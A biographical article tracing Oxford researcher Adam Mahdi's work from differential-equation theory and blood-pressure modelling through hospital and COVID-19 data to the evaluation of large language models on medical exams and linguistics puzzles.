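# Adam Mahdi: from mathematical modelling to the evaluation of AI at Oxford

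## Training in mathematics and models of blood-pressure control

Adam Mahdi is an associate professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, the University of Oxford department that studies the internet and digital technology, where Mahdi leads the Reasoning with Machines Lab. Much of the group's work is on how to test large language models (LLMs), which are programs that are trained on large amounts of text and can answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. An evaluation is any systematic test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to measure and compare models. Mahdi began by proving results about differential equations in Barcelona, then worked on equations for blood-pressure control in North Carolina, and later worked with hospital records and COVID-19 data at Oxford before turning to language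 models.

### From Barcelona to North Carolina

Mahdi earned a doctorate from the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona in 2008. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Adam Mahdi* entry lists his thesis as *Integrable Polynomial Differential Systems and their Perturbations* and his adviser as Jaume Llibre. An older version of the Oxford Internet Institute's *Dr Adam Mahdi* page also lists a master's degree in applied mathematics from the same university.

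*Centers on center manifolds in the Lu system* (Mahdi, Pessoa and Shafer, 2011) and *Integrability of the Nosé–Hoover Equation* (Mahdi and Valls, 2011) place Mahdi in the mathematics department of the University of North Carolina at Charlotte. The second paper also lists a post at the AGH University of Science and Technology in Kraków. By December 2013 Mahdi was publishing from North Carolina State University, where the post was research assistant professor, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's current *Dr Adam Mahdi* page. Neither Oxford profile dates that post, mentions Charlotte or Kraków, or covers the time between the doctorate and the 2011 papers. The MaRDI portal's *Adam Mahdi* page, an incomplete list of mathematical publications, lists no papers from 2009 or 2010 and thirteen from July 2011 to December 2013, nearly all of them in pure mathematics.

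The polynomial differential systems in the thesis title are sets of equations that give the rates of change of several quantities as polynomials in those quantities. A first integral is a non-constant function that keeps the same value along each trajectory, as energy does for a pendulum without friction. In a system of three equations, one first integral confines each trajectory to a surface. A second, independent one confines it to a curve, and the shape of all the trajectories is then known, at least in theory. A system with enough first integrals is called integrable.

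The paper with Claudia Valls, a mathematician in Lisbon, is a typical example. The Nosé–Hoover equation describes a particle exchanging heat with its surroundings, and chemists use the method behind it to keep simulated molecules near a set temperature. When the equation's one adjustable constant, α, is zero, one of the three variables stops changing, and Mahdi and Valls wrote down two first integrals. They argued that for every other value of α, no first integral exists within a broad class named after the French mathematician Gaston Darboux. Functions in this class are built from certain exponentials and from polynomials whose zero sets are surfaces that trajectories cannot leave. The proof consists of listing all the exponentials and polynomials of this kind that the equation allows and showing that they do not combine into a first integral. Twelve years later Ayubov (2023), in a University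 of Manitoba thesis, *Integrability of the Nosé-Hoover equation*, corrected "several major mistakes" in the paper and gave new proofs of the same result.

### The centre-focus problem

Several of Mahdi's papers from these years concern whether an equilibrium, a state in which a system stays put, is a centre or a focus. After a small nudge, the system's trajectory circles a centre for ever on a closed loop, whereas it winds slowly towards or away from a focus. Mathematicians usually study an equilibrium by keeping only the linear terms and looking at the eigenvalues, the numbers that describe growth, decay and rotation. A theorem of Hartman and Grobman justifies this when every eigenvalue has a non-zero real part, which means that the linear terms produce growth or decay in every direction. When the linear terms produce only rotation, the theorem does not apply, and the discarded terms determine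 whether the equilibrium is a centre or a focus.

Take the system

u' = −v − u(u² + v²), v' = u − v(u² + v²),

where the prime means rate of change over time. The linear part, u' = −v and v' = u, carries every point round a circle once every 2π units of time. Write r for the distance from the origin. The rate of change of r² is 2uu' + 2vv'; the rotation terms cancel, and −2r⁴ remains. A trajectory that starts at r = 1 therefore follows r² = 1/(1 + 2t). At t = 12, a little short of two full turns, r² is 1/25 and r has fallen to 0.2. With the sign of the cubic terms reversed, the trajectory spirals outward. Without them it closes up. All three systems have the same linear part.

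Simulation is a poor way to tell such cases apart. Close to the origin, at r = 0.001, one full turn in this example shrinks the radius by about six parts in a million, which can be smaller than the numerical error of an ordinary simulation. In other systems, the drift first appears at a still higher power of r.

Henri Poincaré and Aleksandr Lyapunov reduced the question to algebra. For a planar system of this rotating kind, the equilibrium is a centre exactly when the system has a first integral of the form u² + v² plus higher-order terms. One tries to build this function coefficient by coefficient. Most steps have a unique solution, but at certain steps no free coefficient is left to adjust, and the construction can continue only if a leftover term is zero. These leftovers, called focus quantities, are polynomials in the coefficients of the original system. The equilibrium is a centre if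 they are all zero and a focus otherwise. In the worked example, u² + v² changes at the rate −2(u² + v²)², so the first focus quantity is −2 and the construction fails there. For planar systems with quadratic terms, Henri Dulac and Willem Kapteyn found the complete conditions early in the twentieth century, and the first three focus quantities are enough to decide the question.

Mahdi worked on the version with three variables. Its trajectories collapse along one direction towards a curved surface, the centre manifold, and the problem is whether trajectories on that surface form closed loops. Approximating the surface by a power series is risky because the series may not converge. Edneral, Mahdi and colleagues (2012) avoided this approximation in *The Center Problem on a Center Manifold in ℝ3*. Lyapunov had shown that the surface has a centre exactly when the system has a first integral in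 the surrounding space, so they computed the focus quantities directly from the three original equations. These quantities are polynomials that grow very quickly. In the quadratic family they studied, the first non-trivial one is a short product, and the next three have 37, about 200 and about 800 terms.

The question has engineering uses. Francis Moon and Richard Rand proposed a three-equation model for controlling flexible structures in space, and showed that vibrations die out when a certain combination of the control coefficients is negative. In *Stability and Periodic Oscillations in the Moon-Rand Systems*, Mahdi, Romanovski and Shafer determined what happens when that combination is zero. For the polynomial version of the model, they found two further quantities to check in turn, and showed that the system has a centre if both are also zero. They also reported that such computations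 become intractable with only a few parameters.

### Seven families of centres

That obstacle is the subject of Mahdi, Pessoa and Hauenstein (2017), in *A Hybrid Symbolic-Numerical Approach to the Center-Focus Problem*. Claudio Pessoa, of São Paulo State University, had already worked with Mahdi on the Lü system; Jonathan Hauenstein, of the University of Notre Dame, brought the numerical method. Their system is

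u' = −v + h, v' = u + h, w' = −w + h,

where h is the same quadratic expression in all three equations, with six free coefficients, one each for u², v², w², uv, uw and vw. The aim was to find every choice of the six that gives a centre.

Mahdi had already obtained the first eight focus quantities for this family in a 2013 paper. The hard part was finding where they all vanish together. That set of common zeros has several separate pieces, each a candidate family of centres. The two standard algorithms separate the pieces with Gröbner bases, which are found by repeatedly combining the polynomials to produce an equivalent set that is easier to analyse. With six parameters, neither algorithm could finish, even in modular arithmetic, which keeps the whole numbers small.

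Numerical algebraic geometry works with the solutions of a system without rewriting the equations. The method starts from an easy system with known solutions, gradually deforms it into the hard one, and tracks each solution along the way. Including a random complex number in the deformation prevents problems along these paths with probability one. A curve or surface of solutions has infinitely many points, so the computer stores only those where a random flat slice intersects it. Mahdi and colleagues added the focus quantities one at a time, narrowing the remaining solution set at each stage.

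After rescaling, they had to treat only two values of the vw coefficient, 0 and 1. At 0, the first three focus quantities left five flat pieces and a curved piece of degree 39. The fourth reduced the curved piece to 189 points, of which 19 were real. Fourteen of the real points did not belong to a family already found, and only two of those also satisfied the fifth focus quantity. Each value of the coefficient gave five cases. The computer produced these as decimals, and an algorithm that looks for whole-number relations among decimals recovered the exact equations.

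The ten cases merge into seven families, each a flat subspace of the six-dimensional space of coefficients, as Mahdi had conjectured in 2013:

- In the largest family, which has three free coefficients, every term of h contains w. The plane w = 0 is then the centre manifold, and the motion on it is a pure rotation.
- In two families h does not contain w at all, and the coefficients of u² and v² are equal in one and opposite in the other. The first two equations then form a planar system of their own.
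- Three more families also have two free coefficients each. In each of them the authors found an explicit curved surface that serves as the centre manifold, and showed that trajectories on it close up.
- The last family is a single line, whose systems have a first integral that is a polynomial of degree four.

The two halves of the theorem rest on somewhat different kinds of evidence. Algebra that a reader can check by hand shows that each family gives a centre. The claim that there are no other families depends on the numerical search having missed nothing. The method tests whether a piece is complete, and its random choices fail with probability zero in exact arithmetic, but computers track paths in rounded arithmetic. This is a small worry for most purposes, and in 2017 there was no other way to get an answer. Mathematicians were still studying three-dimensional systems case by case in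 May 2026, when *Cyclicity of centers on center manifolds in a 3D chaotic system* (2026) applied a known algorithm to another.

### The baroreflex model

At North Carolina State, Mahdi began to use differential equations to describe the body. His main collaborator was Mette Olufsen, a mathematician there who models the circulation. They studied the baroreflex, which steadies blood pressure over seconds to minutes. Nerve endings in the walls of the aorta and carotid arteries respond to stretch. When pressure falls, they fire less often, and the brain raises the heart rate and tightens the vessels. Researchers can measure blood pressure and heart rate from outside the body but cannot easily record the steps in between without disturbing the reflex.

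Mahdi, Sturdy and colleagues (2013), in *Modeling the Afferent Dynamics of the Baroreflex Control System*, with Johnny Ottesen and Olufsen as the other two authors, modelled the first half of the loop, from pressure to nerve signal. Theirs is a mechanistic model, a set of equations in which each part stands for a biological process, and it has three linked submodels:

- The wall submodel converts blood pressure into stretch of the artery. The authors tried a linear elastic wall, a nonlinear one that stiffens at high pressure, and a viscoelastic one, which also deforms gradually over time.
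- The receptor submodel converts that into stretch of the nerve ending. It consists of a spring joined to one, two or three viscoelastic elements, each a spring and a damper side by side. Every element adds one speed at which the nerve ending relaxes after a change.
- The nerve submodel converts the result into a firing rate, either in simple linear fashion or by an "integrate-and-fire" rule, under which electrical charge builds up, leaks away, and sets off an impulse only if it crosses a threshold.

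The authors tested six combinations. All their data came from published graphs of rat experiments from the 1970s, which they digitised to get six recordings of nerve firing under controlled pressure.

In one recording, the pressure rose and fell smoothly by 5 mmHg around a mean of 127 mmHg. Models with one, two and three viscoelastic elements reached an R² of 0.949, 0.950 and 0.951, respectively. R² measures how much of the variation in the data a model reproduces, and 1 is perfect. Exchanging the wall submodel made no real difference either, so the good fit gave no basis for choosing between the models.

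Four other recordings, in which the pressure jumped from 115 mmHg to 128, 134, 137 or 143, were more informative. A model with a linear wall could fit each jump separately, with an R² between about 0.90 and 0.98, but only with different parameters each time. In the version with one viscoelastic element, an offset in the firing-rate equation rose from 104 for the smallest jump to 201 for the largest. All four recordings came from the same nerve fibre, whose properties should barely have changed. With a single set of parameters for all four, the linear-wall model gave the wrong firing rate before the jump and too small a burst after the smaller jumps, whereas the nonlinear-wall model fitted all the recordings.

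In the sixth recording, the pressure rose from 140 to 180 mmHg for four seconds and then dropped back, after which the nerve briefly stopped firing. A linear nerve submodel could not reproduce this pause properly because it has no threshold below which firing stops, but a model with the integrate-and-fire rule and the nonlinear wall could. R² rose only modestly, from 0.862 to 0.883, so the pause is stronger evidence for the threshold than the improvement in fit.

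A fit of this kind is useful for ruling out models. Among the models tested, those with a linear wall could not account for one fibre's response to four jumps. The nonlinearity could still lie outside the artery wall, because every receptor submodel in the study was linear and a nonlinear one might have done as well. The authors also used all four jumps to set the parameters; fitting three and predicting the fourth would have been a harder test. They could not estimate every parameter from pressure and firing rate alone, so they held some at values taken from the literature or chosen in advance. They acknowledged that the data could not separate slow stretching of the wall from slow stretching of the nerve ending. They preferred two viscoelastic elements because earlier experiments suggested both a fast and a slow adaptation, and they wrote that the numerical fits alone could not have led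 them to that choice. The data came from rats, and the values may not apply to people.

Tlałka, Saxton and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of a fully closed-loop lumped-parameter cardiovascular model with baroreflex*, cite the 2013 paper for its findings that a model needs a nonlinear wall, and an integrate-and-fire nerve to capture the pause. They build their own work on a simpler, widely used baroreflex model by Mauro Ursino. They argue that detailed mechanistic models, such as a later and more elaborate one by Sturdy, are too complex to run in real time alongside a model of the whole circulation. By adjusting only the parameters of the simpler reflex, they cut the error in predicted heart rate from about 15% to 0.4% and the error in the volume pumped per beat from 42% to 0.6%, on data from volunteers while a suction device drew blood towards their legs. This is consistent with Mahdi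 and colleagues' own suggestion that a simple linear firing rate might be enough under normal conditions. The new study cites the 2013 result only as background physiology and does not use it in its model.

Mahdi kept working with Olufsen after his job in North Carolina ended. By 2015 he was at Oxford's Institute of Biomedical Engineering, and *Mathematical Model of the Interaction Between Baroreflex and Cerebral Autoregulation* (Mahdi, Olufsen and Payne, 2015) joined a baroreflex model of heart rate to a model of blood flow in the brain. The data this time were blood pressure and heart rate from people standing up from a chair, which a doctor in Boston had supplied as anonymised patient records. Mahdi, Olufsen and Payne fitted the heart-rate model to those records, used it to infer unmeasured nerve activity, and fed that activity into the model of the brain's blood supply. They computed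 the flow in arbitrary units and presented the result as a qualitative picture of how the two mechanisms might interact.

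## Hospital records, COVID-19 data and the move to the Oxford Internet Institute

As a research fellow at Oxford's Institute of Biomedical Engineering, Mahdi turned from writing equations for blood-pressure control to analysing measurements hospitals had already taken. These data are observational, meaning that researchers did not assign the patients to a treatment or condition. A nurse takes a surgical patient's blood pressure to watch for complications, but the same readings may point to an unrelated heart risk. An older profile from the Oxford Internet Institute describes the aim as using routine National Health Service data to learn about patients' health "beyond the primary reason of admission".

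Mahdi's work began to include machine learning at this stage. His personal page at the Oxford Internet Institute lists a 2017 comparison of two ways of detecting irregular heartbeats from short recordings, and a 2019 model for predicting sepsis in intensive care. Lionel Tarassenko, an engineering professor who headed the university's Department of Engineering Science in 2017, co-authored the sepsis work, the main blood-pressure studies and later the COVID-19 database.

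### Blood pressure through the hospital night

Nurses in Oxford's hospitals entered vital signs into SEND, an electronic system that engineers and doctors at the university and its hospitals had developed. SEND gives each sign a weight from 0 to 3 according to how abnormal it is, and uses the weights to calculate an Early Warning Score. Hospital policy was to measure every patient's vital signs at least every 12 hours, increasing to every four hours and then every hour as the score worsened.

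*Circadian Blood Pressure Variations Computed From 1.7 Million Measurements* (Mahdi, Watkinson and colleagues, 2019) analysed SEND records from adult wards, excluding intensive care, in four Oxford hospitals between March 2014 and April 2018. The study used each patient's first admission with at least three readings, including one by day and one at night, and two readings at least 24 hours apart. This gave 41,455 admissions and 1.7 million sets of measurements. The median patient had 27 readings over 4.7 days.

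The authors averaged each patient's readings by hour of the day, which reduced every stay to one 24-hour profile, and then averaged the profiles. A patient with twenty readings between 5 and 6 am therefore counts no more towards the 5 am figure than a patient with one. If the authors had pooled the readings, patients with long stays would have dominated the result.

The main finding was that systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading, rose late in the night in patients aged 60 and over. Between the hour starting at 2 am and the hour starting at 5 am, the average rose by 5.4 mmHg in men and 7.3 mmHg in women.

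| Patients | Men (mmHg) | Women (mmHg) |
|---|---|---|
| All | +3.8 | +5.9 |
| Aged 20–39 | −1.3 | +0.9 |
| Aged 60 and over | +5.4 | +7.3 |
| Aged 60 and over, with hypertension | +5.2 | +7.2 |
| Aged 60 and over, without hypertension | +6.1 | +7.7 |

The rise in older patients' blood pressure was about the same whether or not they had been diagnosed with hypertension (persistently high blood pressure) or prescribed medication for it. Outside hospital, researchers measure blood pressure at night with an automatic cuff that people wear for 24 hours. Pressure normally dips during sleep, and people whose pressure rises instead have a higher risk of heart disease and stroke. Researchers usually count a dip when the night-time average is at least 10% below the daytime average. This rule tends to miss a late rise, because low readings soon after midnight offset high ones before dawn.

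Nurses measure sicker patients more often, so the night readings may come disproportionately from them. Mahdi and colleagues gave several reasons to doubt that this explained the finding. Ward staff usually take extra measurements because they fear that blood pressure is too low, but here it rose. Heart rate fell overnight in every age group, although illness would tend to raise it. Younger patients still showed the normal dip in blood pressure. The pattern barely changed when the researchers discarded every set of readings in which another vital sign was abnormal, and it was similar in planned and emergency admissions.

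These are good arguments against the suggestion that illness raised the night readings, but they are weaker against the possibility that the nurses were measuring different people at different hours. About 37% of the patients had a reading between 2 and 3 am, and about 82% had one between 5 and 6 am, shortly before the nurses changed shift. If the 2 am patients were mostly those with worryingly low blood pressure, the average would rise by 5 am even if nobody's own pressure changed. Discarding sets with another abnormal sign would not remove a patient whose only abnormal sign was low blood pressure. Younger patients did not show the rise, which counts against this explanation, though perhaps not decisively, since fewer of them may need 2 am checks. Comparing only patients with readings in both hours would be a more direct test.

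A nurse who fits a cuff at 5 am also disturbs the patient in a way that an automatic cuff may not. The authors replied that being woken would affect patients of all ages and raise their heart rate, but acknowledged that repeated interruptions might deprive older patients of sleep and indirectly raise their blood pressure.

Three of the four authors declared links to Sensyne Health, a British digital health company. Mahdi did consultancy for it, Peter Watkinson worked there part-time and had share options, and Tarassenko was a non-executive director with share options. The university and its hospitals also had commercial ties. Oxford licensed SEND to Drayson Technologies in 2017, according to the NIHR Oxford Biomedical Research Centre's *Industry partnership to deploy digital technology in NHS* (2017). Oxford University Hospitals announced that, under a further agreement, the university and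 the hospital trust would together receive £5 million of Drayson's shares. By August 2018 Sensyne had a research agreement with the same two institutions, according to the centre's *Fourth digital health product developed as part of Sensyne agreement* (2018). The paper concluded that good hospital data might help to identify patients at risk, which favours a company in Sensyne's business. That doesn't make the conclusion wrong, but it is a reason to want a test that could have contradicted it.

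Such a test took some years. Mahdi, Armitage and colleagues (2020), in *Estimated prevalence of hypertension and undiagnosed hypertension in a large inpatient population*, first looked for inpatients whose average blood pressure met the definition of hypertension. They found many with no diagnosis or treatment on record, according to the summary on Mahdi's Oxford Internet Institute page. Hospital records could not show whether these patients still had high blood pressure at home.

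*Screening for hypertension in the inpatient environment (SHINE)* (Armitage, Roman and colleagues, 2026), which Mahdi and Tarassenko co-wrote, followed patients after discharge. It recruited 351 people with no earlier diagnosis of hypertension, of whom 206 completed the study, nearly all by wearing a monitor for 24 hours. Of the 107 whose daytime pressure had been high in hospital, 59 (55%) had daytime hypertension at home, as did 32 of the other 99. Armitage and colleagues concluded that a high hospital average is a reason for a further check but not a diagnosis by itself. They used daytime hospital averages, so it is still unknown whether the late-night rise found in the 2019 study persists after discharge.

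### The OxCOVID19 Database

Mahdi started the OxCOVID19 project at the end of February 2020, according to the University of Oxford's *Understanding the global impact of COVID-19 through Data Science* (2020). Volunteers did much of the early work. Piotr Błaszczyk was the technical lead, and the co-authors included Tarassenko and Bernie Hogan, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute.

To study how school closures related to infections in a region, someone needs the region's case numbers and rules, and probably also figures on people's movements and the weather. Different organisations published these data, and each divided the map differently. *OxCOVID19 Database, a multimodal data repository* (Mahdi, Błaszczyk and colleagues, 2021) gives the United Kingdom as an example. Case counts were available for small, third-level administrative areas, but movement figures covered only first- or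 second-level ones. The weather data came on a grid of squares 12 km across, which did not follow administrative boundaries.

To solve this, the team attached a shared geographical code, the GID, to as many records as possible. The code comes from GADM, an existing database of the world's administrative areas. In CHN.16.4_1, for example, CHN stands for mainland China, 16 for Jiangxi province, 4 for the city of Jingdezhen and the final 1 for the version. Each code has a polygon that traces the area's boundary, so the team could average the weather over all the grid points inside each region. Fewer than 0.5% of second-level regions were too small to contain a grid point. Anyone using the team's database can match cases, rules, movement and weather by code and date.

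Most places were easy to match apart from variations in spelling, but Bogotá was harder. GADM treats the Colombian capital as a second-level area within the department of Cundinamarca, although in practice it has the status of a separate department. Cundinamarca's ordinary code would have covered the capital too, whose figures already had their own record. The team therefore gave Bogotá its second-level code and represented the rest of Cundinamarca as a list of the 114 other second-level codes, which is clumsy but exact. In Norway, where the government had merged counties and moved a few boundaries slightly, they accepted a small inaccuracy to avoid such lists. They could match Scotland's health boards to the codes only approximately, and Latvia's new municipalities not at all.

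At publication, the case and death figures came from 53 sources. These included regional figures for 41 countries, six of which also had figures at the second level. More than 70 small programs collected the raw data twice a day. Sources often changed their format, moved or stopped reporting, so the system raised a warning when the newest figures were more than 14 days old. In January 2021 the database was gaining about 1,600 regional records of cases and deaths a day, along with 11,600 on movement and 41,300 on weather.

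A common code makes figures easier to join but does not improve their quality. Countries tested different numbers of people and counted deaths differently, and those differences remained in the database. Google's movement data came from Android phones and compared visits to places such as shops and workplaces with visits in early 2020, so they do not measure how many people travelled between regions.

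UK Research and Innovation, the national funding body, later paid for an expansion. Pandemic PACT's *A Multimodal COVID-19 Database for Research* lists a grant of about $311,000, with Tarassenko as principal investigator. The Oxford Internet Institute's *A Multimodal COVID-19 Database for Research* dates the project from August 2021 to January 2023, and Mahdi remained the project lead.

### Counting epidemic waves

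*Epidemiological waves* (Harvey, Chan and colleagues, 2023) used the database to study why some countries had more waves of COVID-19 than others. John Harvey, a mathematician at Swansea University, was the first author, and Mahdi, the last author, helped to design the study. Five of the ten authors had also written the database paper. The team took national figures for cases, deaths and government rules up to the end of May 2021 from the database, and testing figures from Our World in Data, another public collection.

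People talked about "waves" throughout the pandemic without an agreed definition, so Mahdi and his co-authors wrote an algorithm to count them. It smooths the daily figures, lists every peak and trough, and merges neighbouring waves that are shorter than 35 days or too shallow. It measures depth by a peak's prominence, which is its height above the lowest level the curve reaches on the way to a higher peak. For cases, the prominence must be at least 61% of the peak's height, so a peak of 1,000 daily cases counts separately only if the figure drops to 390 or below before a higher peak. When the death figures show a wave that the case figures lack, the algorithm restores a case peak it had removed.

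The number of waves depends on the choice of threshold. The algorithm finds two waves in the American curve, where most people would see three, because cases did not fall far enough after the first peak. Harvey and colleagues chose the depth settings partly because the results matched expert opinion. The count is consistent across countries but still depends on a judgement about what a wave is.

They measured how quickly a government responded by counting the days between the cancellation of public events and the country's tenth death. Countries with one wave had typically cancelled events 53.5 days before the tenth death, those with two waves 33.5 days before, and those with three or more 20 days before. Countries that cancelled events more slowly also tended to have more deaths per head. The rank correlation was 0.34, where 0 means no association and 1 means the two rankings agree completely.

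However, total strictness was also positively correlated with deaths, at 0.20 over the whole period and 0.38 when both were measured within the second wave. Harvey and colleagues thought it more likely that rising deaths had led governments to impose stricter rules than that the rules had caused deaths. They wrote that they had "not carried out a causal analysis".

The same caution applies to their conclusion that the findings further confirm the importance of acting early, because the response measure partly reflects when the virus arrived. If two countries both cancelled events on 15 March 2020, but one had its tenth death on 20 March and the other on 10 May, the second would appear to have acted 51 days sooner relative to its epidemic. The second country would also have had less time for another wave before the data ended. If it had fewer deaths, the reason might be the early cancellation,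 the late arrival of the virus, or whatever had kept the virus away, such as fewer international travellers.

To know what a policy did, researchers need to know what would have happened without it, and adding more columns of data does not tell them that. A randomised controlled trial, which assigns people to an intervention or a comparison group by chance, would give an estimate, but governments did not impose lockdowns at random. Researchers can still do better than comparing national totals, for instance by following how transmission changes after a rule comes in. Harvey and colleagues cite several such studies that link restrictions to lower transmission. These studies also depend on assumptions about what else changed at the time.

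### The move to the Oxford Internet Institute

Mahdi was connected to the Oxford Internet Institute well before he took a job there. In May 2020 he and Hogan, who studies social networks, gave an institute webinar on the uses of pandemic data and contact tracing, *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly Data*. That October the University of Oxford reported that students on the institute's course in the fundamentals of social data science would use the database as the main source for their final essays. Hogan is currently listed as the tutor for the course, under the title *Fundamentals of Social Data Science in Python*.

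Mahdi joined the institute in October 2021 as a departmental research lecturer. The profile from the Oxford Internet Institute gives these posts:

- Departmental research lecturer, October 2021 to March 2022.
- Director of the doctoral programme in social data science, October 2021 to January 2023.
- Director of graduate studies, November 2022 to January 2025.
- Associate professor, from April 2022.

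The last title is less certain than the list suggests. In February 2026 the Oxford Internet Institute still listed Mahdi as a senior research fellow since April 2022. By June the profile listed Mahdi as an associate professor from the same date, and its opening sentence used both titles. The institute may have renamed the post and applied the new title to the whole period, or Mahdi may have held both titles for some time. The February text is a poor guide to when any change happened, because it also described Mahdi as the current director of graduate studies, a post that had ended a year earlier.

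At Oxford, Mahdi has also been a fellow of Wolfson College and a lecturer at Lady Margaret Hall, and he is now an associate member of St Antony's College.

Mahdi's stated research interests changed between the same two versions of the profile. In February they were digital health, machine learning, healthcare policy, and social and computational data science. In June they were "LLM and agentic evaluations, AI safety, human-AI interaction", where "agentic" describes AI systems that carry out a series of actions towards a goal. His work had changed direction before the profile was reworded, since the February version already listed a course he taught called Applied Machine Learning with LLMs.

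## The Reasoning with Machines Lab and its tests of language models

Mahdi pursues these newer interests in the Reasoning with Machines Lab. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Reasoning with Machines AI Lab* page, the lab studies how to assess what AI systems can do, how these systems interact with people, and how to interpret their internal workings. Mahdi's institute profile adds AI safety and agents for scientific work.

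The work on scientific agents has produced AgentSLR, a system that conducts systematic reviews (structured searches and summaries of the research on a question). In *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews*, a March 2026 paper, the system searches databases such as PubMed, screens the articles, extracts details of outbreaks and epidemic models, and assembles a report. Human experts then check its output. The lab also publishes the code for MADQA, a benchmark for agents that answer questions about documents.

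### The people in the lab

Andrew Bean has led much of the lab's work on evaluation. According to Bean's *cv*, he studied applied mathematics at Yale, worked for the investment firm Bridgewater Associates from 2017 to 2021, and then took a master's degree at the Oxford Internet Institute. He began a doctorate there in 2022, with Mahdi and Luc Rocher as advisers. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Andrew Bean* page still listed him as a doctoral student in May 2026. Bean is the first author of a study of LLMs on medical exams, a benchmark of linguistics puzzles, a review of 445 benchmarks, and a randomised trial of chatbots with members of the public.

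Harry Mayne, a doctoral student since 2023, works on interpretability and evaluation. Mahdi supervises him with Jakob Foerster of the engineering department (Oxford Internet Institute, *Harry Mayne*). Ryan Kearns, another of Mahdi's doctoral students, studies how to measure AI systems (Oxford Internet Institute, 2026). Karolina Korgul co-wrote the medical-exam study, the benchmark review and a second linguistics benchmark. Felix Krones also co-wrote the medical-exam study.

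Bean co-wrote an interpretability study in which researchers asked models to explain a decision by finding the smallest change to the input that would have altered the decision. According to the abstract on the ACL Anthology's *Andrew M. Bean* page, the models usually made changes too small to alter their own answers, so such explanations can mislead. The lab also lists mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, as part of its approach.

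### Polish medical exams

By 2023 several LLMs had passed medical licensing exams, but the usual benchmarks gave only overall scores for people and models. Two models that both score 80% may fail on the same questions or on entirely different ones, which matters to anyone who wants to use one model to check another.

*Do Large Language Models have Shared Weaknesses in Medical Question Answering?* (Bean, Korgul and colleagues, 2023), on which Mahdi was the last author, compared models question by question. The questions came from five sittings of Poland's final medical examination between 2021 and 2023. The researchers removed 25 questions that the examiners considered inaccurate and 101 repeats, which left 874, each with five possible answers. About 8,000 people take the exam at each sitting, and the results show how many chose each answer.

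The researchers later added models from 2024, bringing the total to 16. GPT-4o scored 84.2%, slightly above the human average of 82.1%, and Claude Opus scored 79.3%. Among the older models, GPT-3.5 scored 64.4% and Llama 2 scored 51.0%, below the pass mark of 56%. Developers have since released several generations of stronger models. Extra training on medical texts did not help much. Med42, which is based on Llama 3 and had this training, scored 72.3%, while Llama 3 itself scored 74.6%. Most models did worst on medical law and ethics, perhaps because their training data mixed the laws of many countries and the exam covered Polish law.

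The more lasting result was that the models tended to miss the same questions. Among the seven leading models, the correlation between two models' right answers ranged from 0.39 to 0.58. GPT-4o and Claude Opus, which come from different companies, had a correlation of 0.58. Together with their overall scores, this implies that both were wrong on about 12% of the questions, compared with about 3% if their errors had been unrelated. Claude Opus therefore missed roughly three-quarters of the questions that GPT-4o missed. Even Llama 3.1 and Phi 3, the pair with the lowest correlation, were both wrong about twice as often as they would have been by chance.

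Bean and colleagues called this "weak evidence" of shared strengths and weaknesses, which seems a little too cautious for this set of questions. The overlap with people was much smaller. The models did better on questions that more people answered correctly, but the correlations were only 0.20 to 0.29, so human scores explained at most about 8% of the variation in a model's answers. What made a question hard for several models was mostly different from what made it hard for medical graduates.

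The authors expected many future models to follow similar patterns, because they would share architectures, training data and training objectives. Their results offer a partial test, since they cover two generations of models. The overlap between models persisted and was generally stronger in the newer generation. GPT-3.5 and most of the newer models also did worse on longer questions, but this effect was no longer statistically significant for GPT-4o and Claude Opus.

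The forecast remains largely untested on current models. Developers have since trained models to work through problems at length before answering, which weakens the argument based on similar training. Higher scores also make the test harder to run. A model that is 97% accurate would miss only about 26 of the 874 questions, and a few ambiguous questions or wrong answer keys could produce much of the remaining overlap.

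The scores may also partly reflect memorisation, since the examiners had published the questions online. Bean and colleagues thought it unlikely that the questions were in the models' training data, because collecting them takes a lot of manual work, but they did not test the models for signs of memorisation.

### Puzzles from linguistics olympiads

Linguistics olympiads offer a way to separate reasoning from memory. They give school students a few sentences in an unfamiliar language, with translations, and ask them to work out the rules. In 2024 Bean led the creation of LingOly, a benchmark of such puzzles. *Can LLMs Generate and Solve Linguistic Olympiad Puzzles?* (2025) reports that it contains 1,133 problems from 90 puzzles set by the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad. Mahdi was not a co-author, according to the list on Bean's personal page, *Andrew M. Bean*. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning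 conference, chose the work as one of 11 oral presentations from more than 1,800 submissions to its datasets track.

The table below illustrates the method with an invented language. The solver sees the first five words in the "original" column and has to work out the sixth.

| Meaning | Original spelling | Disguised spelling |
|---|---|---|
| bird | keti | rugo |
| birds | ketimi | rugobo |
| dog | tolu | gefa |
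| dogs | tolumu | gefaba |
| stone | sepi | nudo |
| stones | ? | ? |

The plural adds *m* and repeats the last vowel, so the answer is *sepimi*. Without the first five rows, nobody could work out the word for "stones". If the language were real and a model still answered *sepimi*, it would have to be using what it had learned in training, or guessing.

The second test keeps all the examples but changes the spelling. Every *k* in the right-hand column becomes *r*, every *e* becomes *u*, and so on. The same reasoning gives *nudobo*. Knowing the original language or having seen the puzzle before no longer helps.

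*LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied this disguise to 82 olympiad puzzles. Mahdi and Bean were joint last authors. Real languages need more care than the invented one. In Turkish, the ending that means "without" is *-siz* after *e* or *i* but *-suz* after *o* or *u*, because the vowels in each pair sound similar. A disguise that split the pairs would make this natural rule arbitrary. The team therefore wrote separate replacement rules for each puzzle and left names and useful loanwords unchanged. The benchmark has 6,995 questions and answers, including the originals and up to six disguised versions of each puzzle. Two medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad checked a sample and confirmed that the same steps still solved the puzzles.

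The best scores were about 0.59 on the original puzzles and 0.48 on the disguised ones, where 1 means every answer matches exactly. GPT-5 scored highest on the disguised puzzles. It reached 0.81 on the easiest puzzles but only about 0.31 on the hardest. Claude 3.7 scored 0.44 when it could reason at length before answering and 0.30 when it could not. These figures come from the March 2026 version of the paper. Several newer generations of models have appeared since GPT-5, so 0.48 is a poor guide to what models can do now. Puzzles of this kind were still in use in August 2026, when *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026) set out an open challenge for AI systems at the International Linguistics Olympiad.

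With the examples removed, GPT-4o answered 8% of the original questions correctly and 2% of the disguised ones. In one case it translated "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh although the puzzle no longer contained the information needed to do so. This is good evidence that some answers on the original benchmark came from knowledge of the language.

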